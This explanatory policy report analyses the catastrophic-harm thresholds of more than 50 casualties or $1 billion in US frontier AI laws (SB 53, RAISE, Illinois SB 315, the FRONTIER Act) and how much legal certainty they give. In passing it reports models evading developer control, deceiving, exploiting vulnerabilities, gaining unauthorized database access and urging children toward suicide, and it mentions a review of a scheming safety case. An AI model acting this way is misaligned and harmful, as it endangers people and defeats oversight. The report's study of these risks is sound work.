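# Numeric harm thresholds in frontier AI law: do they help or hinder risk assessment?

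## What the thresholds say and which laws use them

A harm threshold is a number of casualties, or an amount of damage in dollars, above which a law treats a harm as catastrophic. Three US states use the same threshold in their laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is met when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. California adopted it in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) to match in March 2026, and Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, has the same figures.

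The statutes apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They work mainly through disclosure. A large developer has to explain publicly how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk", summarize its findings when it releases a model, and report certain accidents to the state. The harm threshold is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it determines which possible harms this work has to cover. If a company's testers conclude that a model could help someone kill 200 people with a pathogen, that conclusion belongs in the assessment, but the assessment can leave out a risk whose worst plausible outcome is 20 deaths, though other laws may still apply.

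Legal writers distinguish bright lines from standards. A bright line is a rule that depends on a fixed fact, usually a number, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "unreasonable risk", requires judgment in each case. The AI statutes use a bright line for how severe a harm must be and standards for nearly everything else.

### The definition, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic only if several conditions all hold. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and come from a developer's work on a frontier model or use of one. That activity must "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold, and the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list.

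The words "foreseeable and material" make the definition forward-looking, so a catastrophic risk can exist even if nobody has been hurt. The act gives a number for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood, and it defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material." A developer therefore has to decide for itself whether a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths is material, and a court could later disagree.

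The developer's activity can be development, storage, use or deployment, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Because storage and use count, a model that no customer has used can still pose a catastrophic risk. For example, thieves might copy its weights (the trained model's numerical parameters), or it might cause harm while the developer's own staff are using it.

"Materially contribute" is a loose causation test, since the model need not be the only cause of the harm or even the main one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025, set a stricter test. It required a developer to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. If another person had inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a substantial factor, the other person's conduct had to be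 foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security had to have been a reasonable way to prevent or mitigate the harm. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York dropped this language when it adopted California's definition. New York did keep a clause that allows a developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

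The casualty threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together. It requires "more than 50", so 51 serious injuries would meet it without any deaths, but 50 deaths with no injuries would not. Summaries tend to leave out the injuries. Gluck gives "50+ deaths" as an example of the law's high bar, and a California legislative committee described the risks as those of more than 50 deaths. The statute covers considerably more than that, because many accidents and attacks injure more people than they kill. How much more depends on what counts as a serious injury, which the act does not define.

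Damage above $1 billion meets the threshold even without casualties. It must be damage to or loss of property, including intangible property. A separate section excludes falls in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment at a listed company and the drop in its share price costs investors $5 billion, the damage under the statute is $300 million. Earlier drafts in both states covered damage to "rights in money or property", which reads more broadly than the final wording. The final wording leaves it unclear whether income that a business loses while its systems are down counts as a loss of property.

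The harm must arise from a "single incident", so no one can add separate events together to reach the threshold. The act does not define an incident. California's text has no comma between "property" and "arising from a single incident", so a lawyer could argue that the rule limits only the dollar figure and that casualties may be added up across incidents. The argument looks weak because the list of things the model must be doing is attached to the same phrase. If the phrase did not apply to casualties, neither would the list, and the definition would cover any way a frontier model might contribute to 51 injuries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, adds commas that apply the rule to both casualties and damage.

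The list itself has three entries:

- The model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

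These entries treat human involvement differently. The weapons entry covers assistance, so it applies to a terrorist who builds a weapon with a model's help. The cyberattack entry covers only attacks without meaningful human supervision, so it appears to exclude a criminal who directs a model at each step of an attack on a power grid. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final act kept only unsupervised attacks. The FRONTIER Act partly reverses this narrowing by adding "cyber weapon" to its weapons entry. It also replaces "expert-level" with a test of whether the assistance is publicly available.

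Evading control does not have to involve a crime to count as a catastrophic risk, but like everything else on the list, it must carry a risk of harm above the threshold. A model that evades its restrictions in a way that could not hurt anyone is therefore not a catastrophic risk in this sense.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the model outputs but that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, which keeps military and intelligence uses out. The third is risk of harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third exclusion adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. The first matters more, because it requires comparing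 the model's output with what someone could have learned from books and websites.

California enacted the definition twice. The whistleblower version, in the Labor Code, has the same numbers but covers any of a frontier developer's foundation models, with no minimum computing power. An employee can therefore raise a catastrophic risk from one of the developer's smaller models, even though the developer's published assessments need not mention that risk.

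New York and Illinois adopted the main definition almost word for word, including its exclusions and equity rule. It appears in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment to RAISE, and in Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A lawyer who settles what "single incident" means in one state will have a strong argument for the same reading in the other two.

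### How the numbers changed

The 50-person threshold traces back to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a stricter bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener, that passed both houses in August 2024. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed that spring, referred to "mass casualties" from weapons without giving a number of people, and set a $500 million threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by autonomous models. The version that passed used the term "critical harm", and ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage among the critical harms. The bill would have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

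Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of AI systems. He convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's recommendations and relied on transparency. New York's legislature passed its first version of RAISE in June 2025, with its own threshold.

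| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, as passed, August 2024 | "mass casualties", no figure | at least $500 million | vetoed September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed, June 2025 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | signed December 2025, then repealed and replaced |
| California SB 53, draft of July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | superseded |
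| California SB 53, as signed, September 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | in force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, March 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, as signed, July 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | starts January 1, 2027; framework duty from January 1, 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | bill, introduced in the House |

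Only California's law is in force today. The law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that would bring it close to California's act. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amendments repealed the entire June text. In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

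SB 53's casualty threshold fell from 100 in the July draft to 50 in the signed act, which broadened the law, but another edit narrowed it. The draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. The signed act counts only harm from a single incident. If ten linked attacks each injured 12 people, the draft could have treated them as one course of conduct, and the total of 120 would have passed its threshold of 100. Under the signed act, the attacks would pass the threshold of 50 only if a court accepted that all ten were a single incident.

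In an analysis for a September 11 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that changes made to address opponents' concerns had narrowed the bill in several significant ways. It listed, among others, the exclusions for public information and lawful federal activity, the equity rule, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It did not list the halving of the casualty figure, presumably because that change widened the bill.

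New York's rewrite of its June text was similarly mixed. It made the threshold easier to meet by lowering the casualty figure, dropping the demanding causation test and adding loss of control to the listed model behaviors. It also made the threshold harder to meet by introducing the single-incident rule and replacing a broad class of crimes (any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence) with the short Californian list. Comparing these laws by their headline figures alone will therefore often give the wrong direction of change.

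The dollar figure has changed less. It doubled from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in its successors and has stayed there since. The older texts use "at least" and the newer ones use "more than", which would matter only for a harm exactly at the threshold.

### What rests on the definition

In all three states the definition triggers much the same duties:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
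- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and a large one must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.
- A large frontier developer must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless it has another schedule.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
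- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith.
- In California and Illinois, though not New York, a developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a large one must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation. The other two states set the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

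None of these duties forbids a company to release a dangerous model. The current state laws leave that decision to the developer and require it to describe how it decides. The June 2025 version of RAISE, by contrast, barred deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would go further than the current state laws for the very largest companies. Licensed private verifiers would assess whether a company's risk controls are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Other proposals attach different legal consequences to a similar threshold, including Illinois SB 3444, which deals with liability, and a draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic.

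Risk assessment depends entirely on the harm threshold, but incident reporting depends on it only in part. The threshold matters for two of the four kinds of "critical safety incident", which are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and deception by a model that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The other two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, are reportable in the three states if they result in a single death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would make them reportable even without an injury. The common description of these laws as excluding anything under 50 casualties is therefore accurate for risk assessment but not for incident reporting.

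Each large developer must also describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may set several tiers. A company might, for example, treat a model as dangerous once it can guide a novice through most steps of making a known pathogen. The company chooses that test, and the statute specifies only the scale of harm to test for. Someone still has to estimate whether a model that passes or fails a given test could plausibly contribute to more than 50 casualties, and the statutes give no method for doing so.

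### Harm thresholds and coverage thresholds

Debate about these laws often confuses harm thresholds, which describe an outcome, with coverage thresholds, which use computing power, revenue or spending to decide which companies a law applies to. California, New York and Illinois use two coverage thresholds. A company counts as a frontier developer at 10^26 operations, and as a large one if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, as do the penalties for failing to publish, report or follow a framework.

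The coverage thresholds, which are based on revenue and computing power, are more clear-cut than the harm threshold. A company can look up its revenue and quickly estimate its computing power, but someone has to judge in advance whether its model might contribute to 51 serious injuries.

Coverage thresholds have also varied far more from text to text. The June 2025 version of RAISE set its threshold at $100 million in spending on computing power, and also covered some cheaper models that developers had trained on the output of larger ones. Within about two months, SB 53 went from no revenue test to a proposed threshold of $100 million and then to $500 million. The FRONTIER Act has two tiers, both measured over three years. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a very large one, those figures rise to $5 billion and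 $10 billion.

Lawmakers plan to keep revising the coverage thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the coverage thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, based on inflation and other factors. The bill does not extend this power to the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. State agencies in New York and Illinois may recommend updates to their acts in general. None of these acts or bills adjusts the dollar figure for inflation, so its real value will slowly fall unless legislators raise it.

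The FRONTIER Act would link the two kinds of threshold by requiring the Under Secretary to set coverage figures that include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. The harm threshold would then help determine who is regulated as well as what they must assess. California's legislators conceded in their findings that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be necessary when they do.

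Complaints about the burden on small firms are usually about coverage thresholds, and changing the 50-person figure would do little to address them. The dispute over the harm threshold is about whether a fixed number works better than a judgment, and whether more than 50 people or $1 billion, counted per incident, is the right number. SB 1047 combined a judgment and a number in the same phrase, leaving "mass casualties" undefined but setting damage at $500 million, and its successors set a number for each. Someone can want a fixed number and still think this one is wrong, or prefer a judgment and still accept 50 as a reasonable guess at where that judgment would set the threshold.

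## How much legal certainty a fixed number gives

The main economic argument for bright lines is about cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, pointed out that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because legislators have to work out its content before anyone acts. A standard costs more to use, because everyone who has to obey it must guess what it requires, and a judge must later decide whether they guessed correctly. Kaplow also argued that people who can cheaply find out how a rule applies to their plans are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

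Writing a rule takes effort once, but the rule saves effort every time someone applies it. Rules are therefore most worthwhile for questions that come up constantly, such as how fast to drive. Few companies train frontier AI models, and those that do can afford lawyers and safety staff to work through a hard question. Because a fixed number saves them only modest effort on interpretation, the case for one has to rest mainly on the advance notice it gives and the limits it places on officials.

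The drawback of a rule is that it covers some cases that don't matter and misses some that do. Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, and this poor fit has more to do with complexity. Legislators can fix a rule in advance and still make it detailed. A more detailed rule on severity might have separate figures for deaths, injuries and days without electricity. The state AI laws have only two figures, one for people and one for property.

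In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this debate to frontier AI, contrasting a 70 mph speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. They say specific rules give more legal certainty and make compliance easier to verify, but go out of date quickly and encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes. They recommend that governments start mostly with broad principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and probably add more rules as knowledge improves. Their reasons include regulators' limited expertise and the newness of many safety practices.

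California's act largely follows that advice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an approach that lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The harm threshold is an exception, since it was specific from the start. A reasonable defense of this exception is that developers may know more than regulators about how to test a model, but they have no special expertise in how many casualties a society should regard as catastrophic, so legislators can decide that as well as anyone.

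### Who wants the number

Some policy analysts and researchers value the definition because it gives officials something to check. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that it gives regulators and courts a concrete duty to hold companies to, where before there was only general debate about AI safety. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, credits SB 53's figures with providing "clear trigger points" but criticizes what they leave out. A number can also be useful to people the law does not bind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety argument had no definition of "severe harm", so they built one partly from New York's figures.

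Industry has also asked for certainty, but not necessarily through a casualty figure. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports the request and quotes the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who called OpenAI's professed interest in harmonized rules disingenuous. Whatever its motive, the company was asking for one set of duties in place of several, and the European rules define their central term without a casualty figure.

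Opponents of SB 53 also won changes that limited officials' discretion. According to the California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Legislators also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", which left companies with one term to interpret instead of two.

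Legislators took certainty more seriously for the coverage thresholds than for the harm threshold. Goodwin explains that when California's Department of Technology reviews who counts as a frontier developer, it has to consider how easily a company can tell whether it is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer. No similar instruction applies to "catastrophic risk", although it is much harder to tell whether a risk meets that definition and to verify the answer.

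### Comparing the number with a forecast

A developer preparing a risk assessment can't measure harm against a threshold the way a police officer checks a radar reading against the speed limit. The incident hasn't happened, so the developer can only estimate how likely it is. Because "material" has no definition, one company could include a risk in its assessment and another could leave it out, even if they had the same evidence and read the number the same way.

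The definition also sets no time period. A risk of 1 in 1,000 each year comes to about 1 in 100 over ten years, and a company could defend using either figure. Even with a perfect forecast, the company could not be sure whether it had a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

The state laws fix only the severity of harm, but two research papers suggest that probability should count too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's framework for promising to prevent "widespread economic damage" without explaining how much damage that is. A dollar figure like California's would help with that complaint, but the paper also calls for companies to state how much risk they will tolerate in terms of both probability and severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) would base thresholds on expected harm, which combines the two.

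A fixed number is easier to apply after an accident. If a model has helped cause an explosion, officials can count the dead and injured and estimate the damage, though by then it is too late to prevent the deaths. The state laws use the threshold this way when they require developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. SB 1047 came to rely on this use more heavily. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a late amendment, requested by Anthropic, would have let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The amendment made the number easier to apply but, according to the article, significantly weakened the bill's protection.

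### The terms that still need judgment

"Material" probably matters most, because it decides how likely a harm has to be. A court might look to securities law, where companies must disclose material information to investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of a possible future event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court borrowed that approach for SB 53, a remote chance of 5,000 deaths could be material while the same chance of 60 deaths was not. Fifty would then be only a minimum, and above it the probability required would fall as the number of deaths rose. A court could instead read "material" as "not trivial", which would bring in many more risks.

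"Foreseeable" has a longer history in negligence law. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have expected the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events. Under that test, more harms become foreseeable as evidence accumulates. Singer and colleagues note that since SB 53 passed, models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. A developer could once have called such conduct speculative but would find that difficult now. This is an advantage of a standard over a number, because its application can change with the facts without new legislation.

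Published accounts already paraphrase the causation test, "materially contribute", in different ways. Goodwin's summary describes a risk that use of a model "could cause" the harm. QOSHE's *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a partial repost of a Vox article, describes an event in which the model "plays a meaningful role", and adds that courts would have to work out how to determine fault. These two tests could give different results for a trained chemist who would have needed six weeks to make a nerve agent but needs four with a model's help. It would be hard to say that the model caused the attack, but saving the chemist two weeks might well count as a meaningful role. The answer also depends on assumptions about what the chemist would have done without the model, which gives a company some room to keep a risk below the threshold.

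The casualty count can depend on how "serious injury" is defined, and California has more than one definition for other purposes. The Penal Code's definition for battery includes loss of consciousness, concussion and broken bones. The definition in the state's workplace safety law mainly covers injuries that require inpatient hospital treatment, beyond observation and tests, or that involve an amputation or similar permanent damage. Suppose a gas release makes 60 people lose consciousness and 20 of them need inpatient treatment. Under the first definition there are 60 serious injuries, enough to exceed the threshold, but under the second there are probably only 20. SB 53 does not specify which definition applies, and a court might use neither.

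The EU's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to a person's health", and Gomez and colleagues also object that developers have no way to measure when harm becomes serious. The same objection applies to the American threshold of 50 serious injuries, which they treat as clear, because that threshold is only as exact as the definition of a serious injury.

For cyberattacks and crimes by a model, whether there was "meaningful human oversight" can decide whether an incident qualifies before anyone counts casualties. Most people would say there is oversight when a person approves every command an AI agent proposes, and none when a person starts the agent in the evening and reads a summary the next morning. An operator who can stop the agent at any time but rarely looks at what it is doing falls between these cases, and this arrangement is probably common for long tasks. The statute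 does not specify whether the power to intervene is enough.

Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst who opposed SB 53, complained about this phrase in *More on SB 53*, a post from the bill's last weeks in the legislature. Chilson also called "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" vague, and wanted legislators to fix what the post describes as a fundamental mischaracterization of risk. Part of the worry was that an employee who expects to lose their job could allege retaliation for a safety complaint and ask a judge to freeze the dismissal. Chilson argued that this would take hardly any evidence, because the terms are vague and the employee needs only "reasonable cause".

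The number offers companies some protection here. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition relatively broad but notes that it covers only certain types of risk above a high threshold. An employee who complained about biased hiring software could not plausibly claim to have warned of a catastrophic risk. But the act also protects reports that a large developer has violated the act, for example by failing to report an incident. An employee who reports such a violation may not have to allege more than 50 casualties, so part of Chilson's objection still holds.

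### How long the uncertainty would last

OpenAI warned California's lawmakers that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", according to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, looked like a simple requirement to protect the environment, but Semafor blames it for decades of legal battles over building. The comparison is weak on who can sue. Private groups can and often do sue under CEQA. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a bad risk assessment, and employees can sue only over retaliation, so a flood of lawsuits seems unlikely.

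But a shortage of lawsuits prolongs uncertainty, because courts clarify vague terms by deciding cases. With few possible defendants and one possible plaintiff, it could be years before a court gives an authoritative interpretation of "foreseeable and material". The first might well come from an employment dispute, where the judge would decide whether an employee had reasonable grounds for concern, not whether a company's risk assessment was adequate.

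The history of SB 1047 shows that a familiar legal standard can sometimes give more certainty than new language that sounds more specific. An early version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Critics claimed that developers would have to prove a model could never cause a catastrophe, although the text expressly did not require full certainty. Legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care". Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous but more certain, because courts have interpreted reasonable care for hundreds of years. Courts have no comparable record of deciding when a model "materially contributes" to 51 injuries.

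### Other ways to write the test

New York tried combining the number with a general standard. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act banned deployment when there was an "unreasonable risk" of harm above the threshold. SB 1047 had also combined the two. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explained that whether a developer had used reasonable care would have depended partly on the quality of its safety plan and whether it followed the plan.

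Misjudging a risk has much more serious consequences under a ban than under a disclosure law. Under a disclosure law, a company that misjudges whether a risk is material might omit something from a report, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives it some protection. Under New York's ban, a company that misjudged whether a risk was unreasonable could have released a model illegally and faced a penalty ten times the current maximum. The number would have defined which harms the company had to consider, but not how improbable they had to be before it could release the model.

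The March 2026 amendments removed the ban. Developers in New York will still have to decide which risks are material enough to assess, but they will not need a legal opinion on what counts as unreasonable before every release. Removing the ban probably did more for legal certainty than any change to the casualty figure could have. But New York also gave up its power to penalize a company simply for releasing a model that is too dangerous. Supporters of the ban could reasonably reply that "unreasonable risk" is a familiar idea in negligence law, and that companies in other dangerous industries operate under it.

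The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the number as one part of a risk-benefit test. A very large developer would have to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means reducing risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Unlike the state definition, the test explicitly requires someone to consider how probability and severity combine. It also requires a harder judgment than any in the state laws, because someone has to compare benefits such as faster drug research or cheaper software with a small chance of mass deaths, and the bill gives no unit for the comparison.

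The test also treats benefits and harms unequally. It counts all anticipated benefits, but the only harms it counts are catastrophic risks, which have to be above the threshold. Suppose a model would save businesses $2 billion a year in small amounts and would also enable $2 billion a year of fraud in small amounts. The test would count all of the savings and none of the fraud, because no single incident would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The threshold can therefore change the result of a balancing test, whereas in a disclosure law it limits what a company has to write about.

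The bill would make up for some of the vagueness by settling details in advance. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to issue regulations on frameworks and on licensing the private verifiers who conduct assessments. License applicants would have to submit a plan describing their benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. If developers could see these plans, they would know roughly what tests their models had to pass. In Kaplow's terms, much of the standard's content would then be settled before the companies acted, as it is with a rule.

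This would not make the outcome fully predictable. Verifiers could use different methods, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier could also lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not fixed it. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to be cautious in borderline cases, whatever the cost-benefit calculation suggested.

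The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure. The definition covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". Nearly every part of this needs interpretation, and a company reading only the definition would know less about how severe a harm must be than it would under California's law.

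The EU regains some of that certainty by listing specific risks. According to Gomez and colleagues, its code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies four areas of high risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. A company assessing whether its model could help make a biological weapon does not first have to predict whether an attack would injure more than 50 people. California also has a list, but a risk on it counts only if the predicted harm is large enough. The European approach gives more certainty about harms within the four areas, but less about other harms.

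The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is harder to apply than a fixed number because it includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. They prefer the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, which use several measurable figures, such as 100,000 affected clients. Those figures are practical largely because a bank applies them to a failure that has already begun.

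### Where the number settles the question

The American threshold is clearest for harms far below it. Goodwin contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. A developer can be confident that an unfair loan decision or a single leaked medical record is not a catastrophic risk, and no attorney general can change that by reading "catastrophic" more broadly. If the law had instead used a phrase such as "serious harm to the public", the developer would have had to worry about both cases.

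The answer on severity is also clear for an engineered virus that could plausibly kill thousands of people, but the number adds little there because "mass casualties" would have covered it too. The number helps least in the difficult cases close to the threshold, where a precise figure should matter most. If experts think a cyberattack on a hospital network could injure anywhere from ten to 300 people, a developer who knows the threshold is 50 still can't tell which side of it the attack falls on.

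The threshold therefore removes most of the doubt about how severe a harm must be, and limits officials' power to change the required severity. Companies still have to decide how likely the harm must be and over what period, how much a model must contribute, which injuries count, and how much human supervision excludes an attack from the definition.

A company can create more certainty by writing a precise framework. If it promises not to release a model that scores above a stated level on a test of biological weapons knowledge, the attorney general can compare the measured score with that level. Such a promise is much closer to a speed limit than anything in the statute. But a precise promise is also easier to break, and California can penalize a company for failing to follow its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might recommend vaguer wording. Singer and colleagues list how detailed these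 frameworks should be among the choices California makes as it begins to implement the law.

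## Where the numbers come from and whether they are arbitrary

Anyone who wants to defend or change a fixed threshold needs to know why legislators chose it, even though a company can comply without knowing. California lawmakers used $500 million in 2024, then 100 people or $1 billion, then 50 people or $1 billion. The legislative record doesn't appear to explain why those amounts were better than others, and neither the committee staff who analyzed the bills nor the senator who wrote them seems to have explained it publicly.

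### What legislators said

The closest thing to an explanation is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the July hearing, when the casualty figure was still 100. Staff wrote that this "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". That is a reason for a high number, but it would support 30 or 1,000 about as well as 100. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), has a figure of 50, omits that sentence and gives no other reason for the number.

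Both times, staff linked the definition to advice from the governor's working group, which had told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The advice helps explain why the definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere. It doesn't explain the size of the threshold, because a model could add a marginal risk of five deaths or of 5,000.

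The hearings add little. At the September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener went through the latest amendments to his bill. He mentioned the computing figure, the revenue figure and the $1 million penalty, but not the halving of the casualty figure, and no one asked about it. When the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked what the worst scenario was, Wiener named kinds of harm, such as weapons and attacks on the banking system or the electric grid. He then brought up models that had tried to get children to commit suicide, and said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A single suicide is far below the threshold, so he doesn't seem to have had the casualty figure in mind in that exchange.

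A year earlier, he had presented SB 1047's dollar figure in much the same way. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) records his opening statement, in which he defined catastrophic harm as involving certain weapons "or harm exceeding $500 million" and moved on. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, gave the examples of wiping out California's electric grid and causing another global pandemic. Either would cost many times $500 million, so the examples don't help in choosing between $500 million and $5 billion. The figure was also less of a cutoff in that bill because, according to the same committee's June 2024 analysis, critical harm included other grave harms "of comparable severity", which made $500 million partly a benchmark for judgment.

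Legislators did give reasons for the coverage thresholds. Staff traced the proposed $100 million revenue figure to Anthropic's transparency framework and said it would spare smaller startups. According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener told the July 2025 hearing that he did not want to "sweep up startups". Staff also compared the computing figure with the European Union's, which is one-tenth as large.

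Opponents concentrated on the coverage thresholds too. When a California Chamber of Commerce lobbyist complained of "arbitrary thresholds" in June 2024, she meant the ones that decided which models SB 1047 would cover. In September 2025 the Chamber and two technology trade groups wrote a letter attacking SB 53's revenue figure and penalties and asking for a "brightline threshold" for whistleblower complaints. The passages the committee printed contain no objection to the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Anthropic's letter of support omitted both figures and described the risks as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages".

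This lack of interest is understandable. A revenue threshold determines which companies must pay for compliance, so each company knows whether it wants the figure raised or lowered. The casualty figure only changes what an assessment covers, and few companies could have predicted whether 50 or 100 would be worse for them.

SB 53's July draft and the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 both used thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, so one set of drafters probably copied the other, or both used a common source. SB 53's threshold of 100 people was later lowered to 50. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the September hearing that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Safety advocates may have won the lower figure in return for cuts elsewhere in the bill, but nobody seems to have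 said so publicly.

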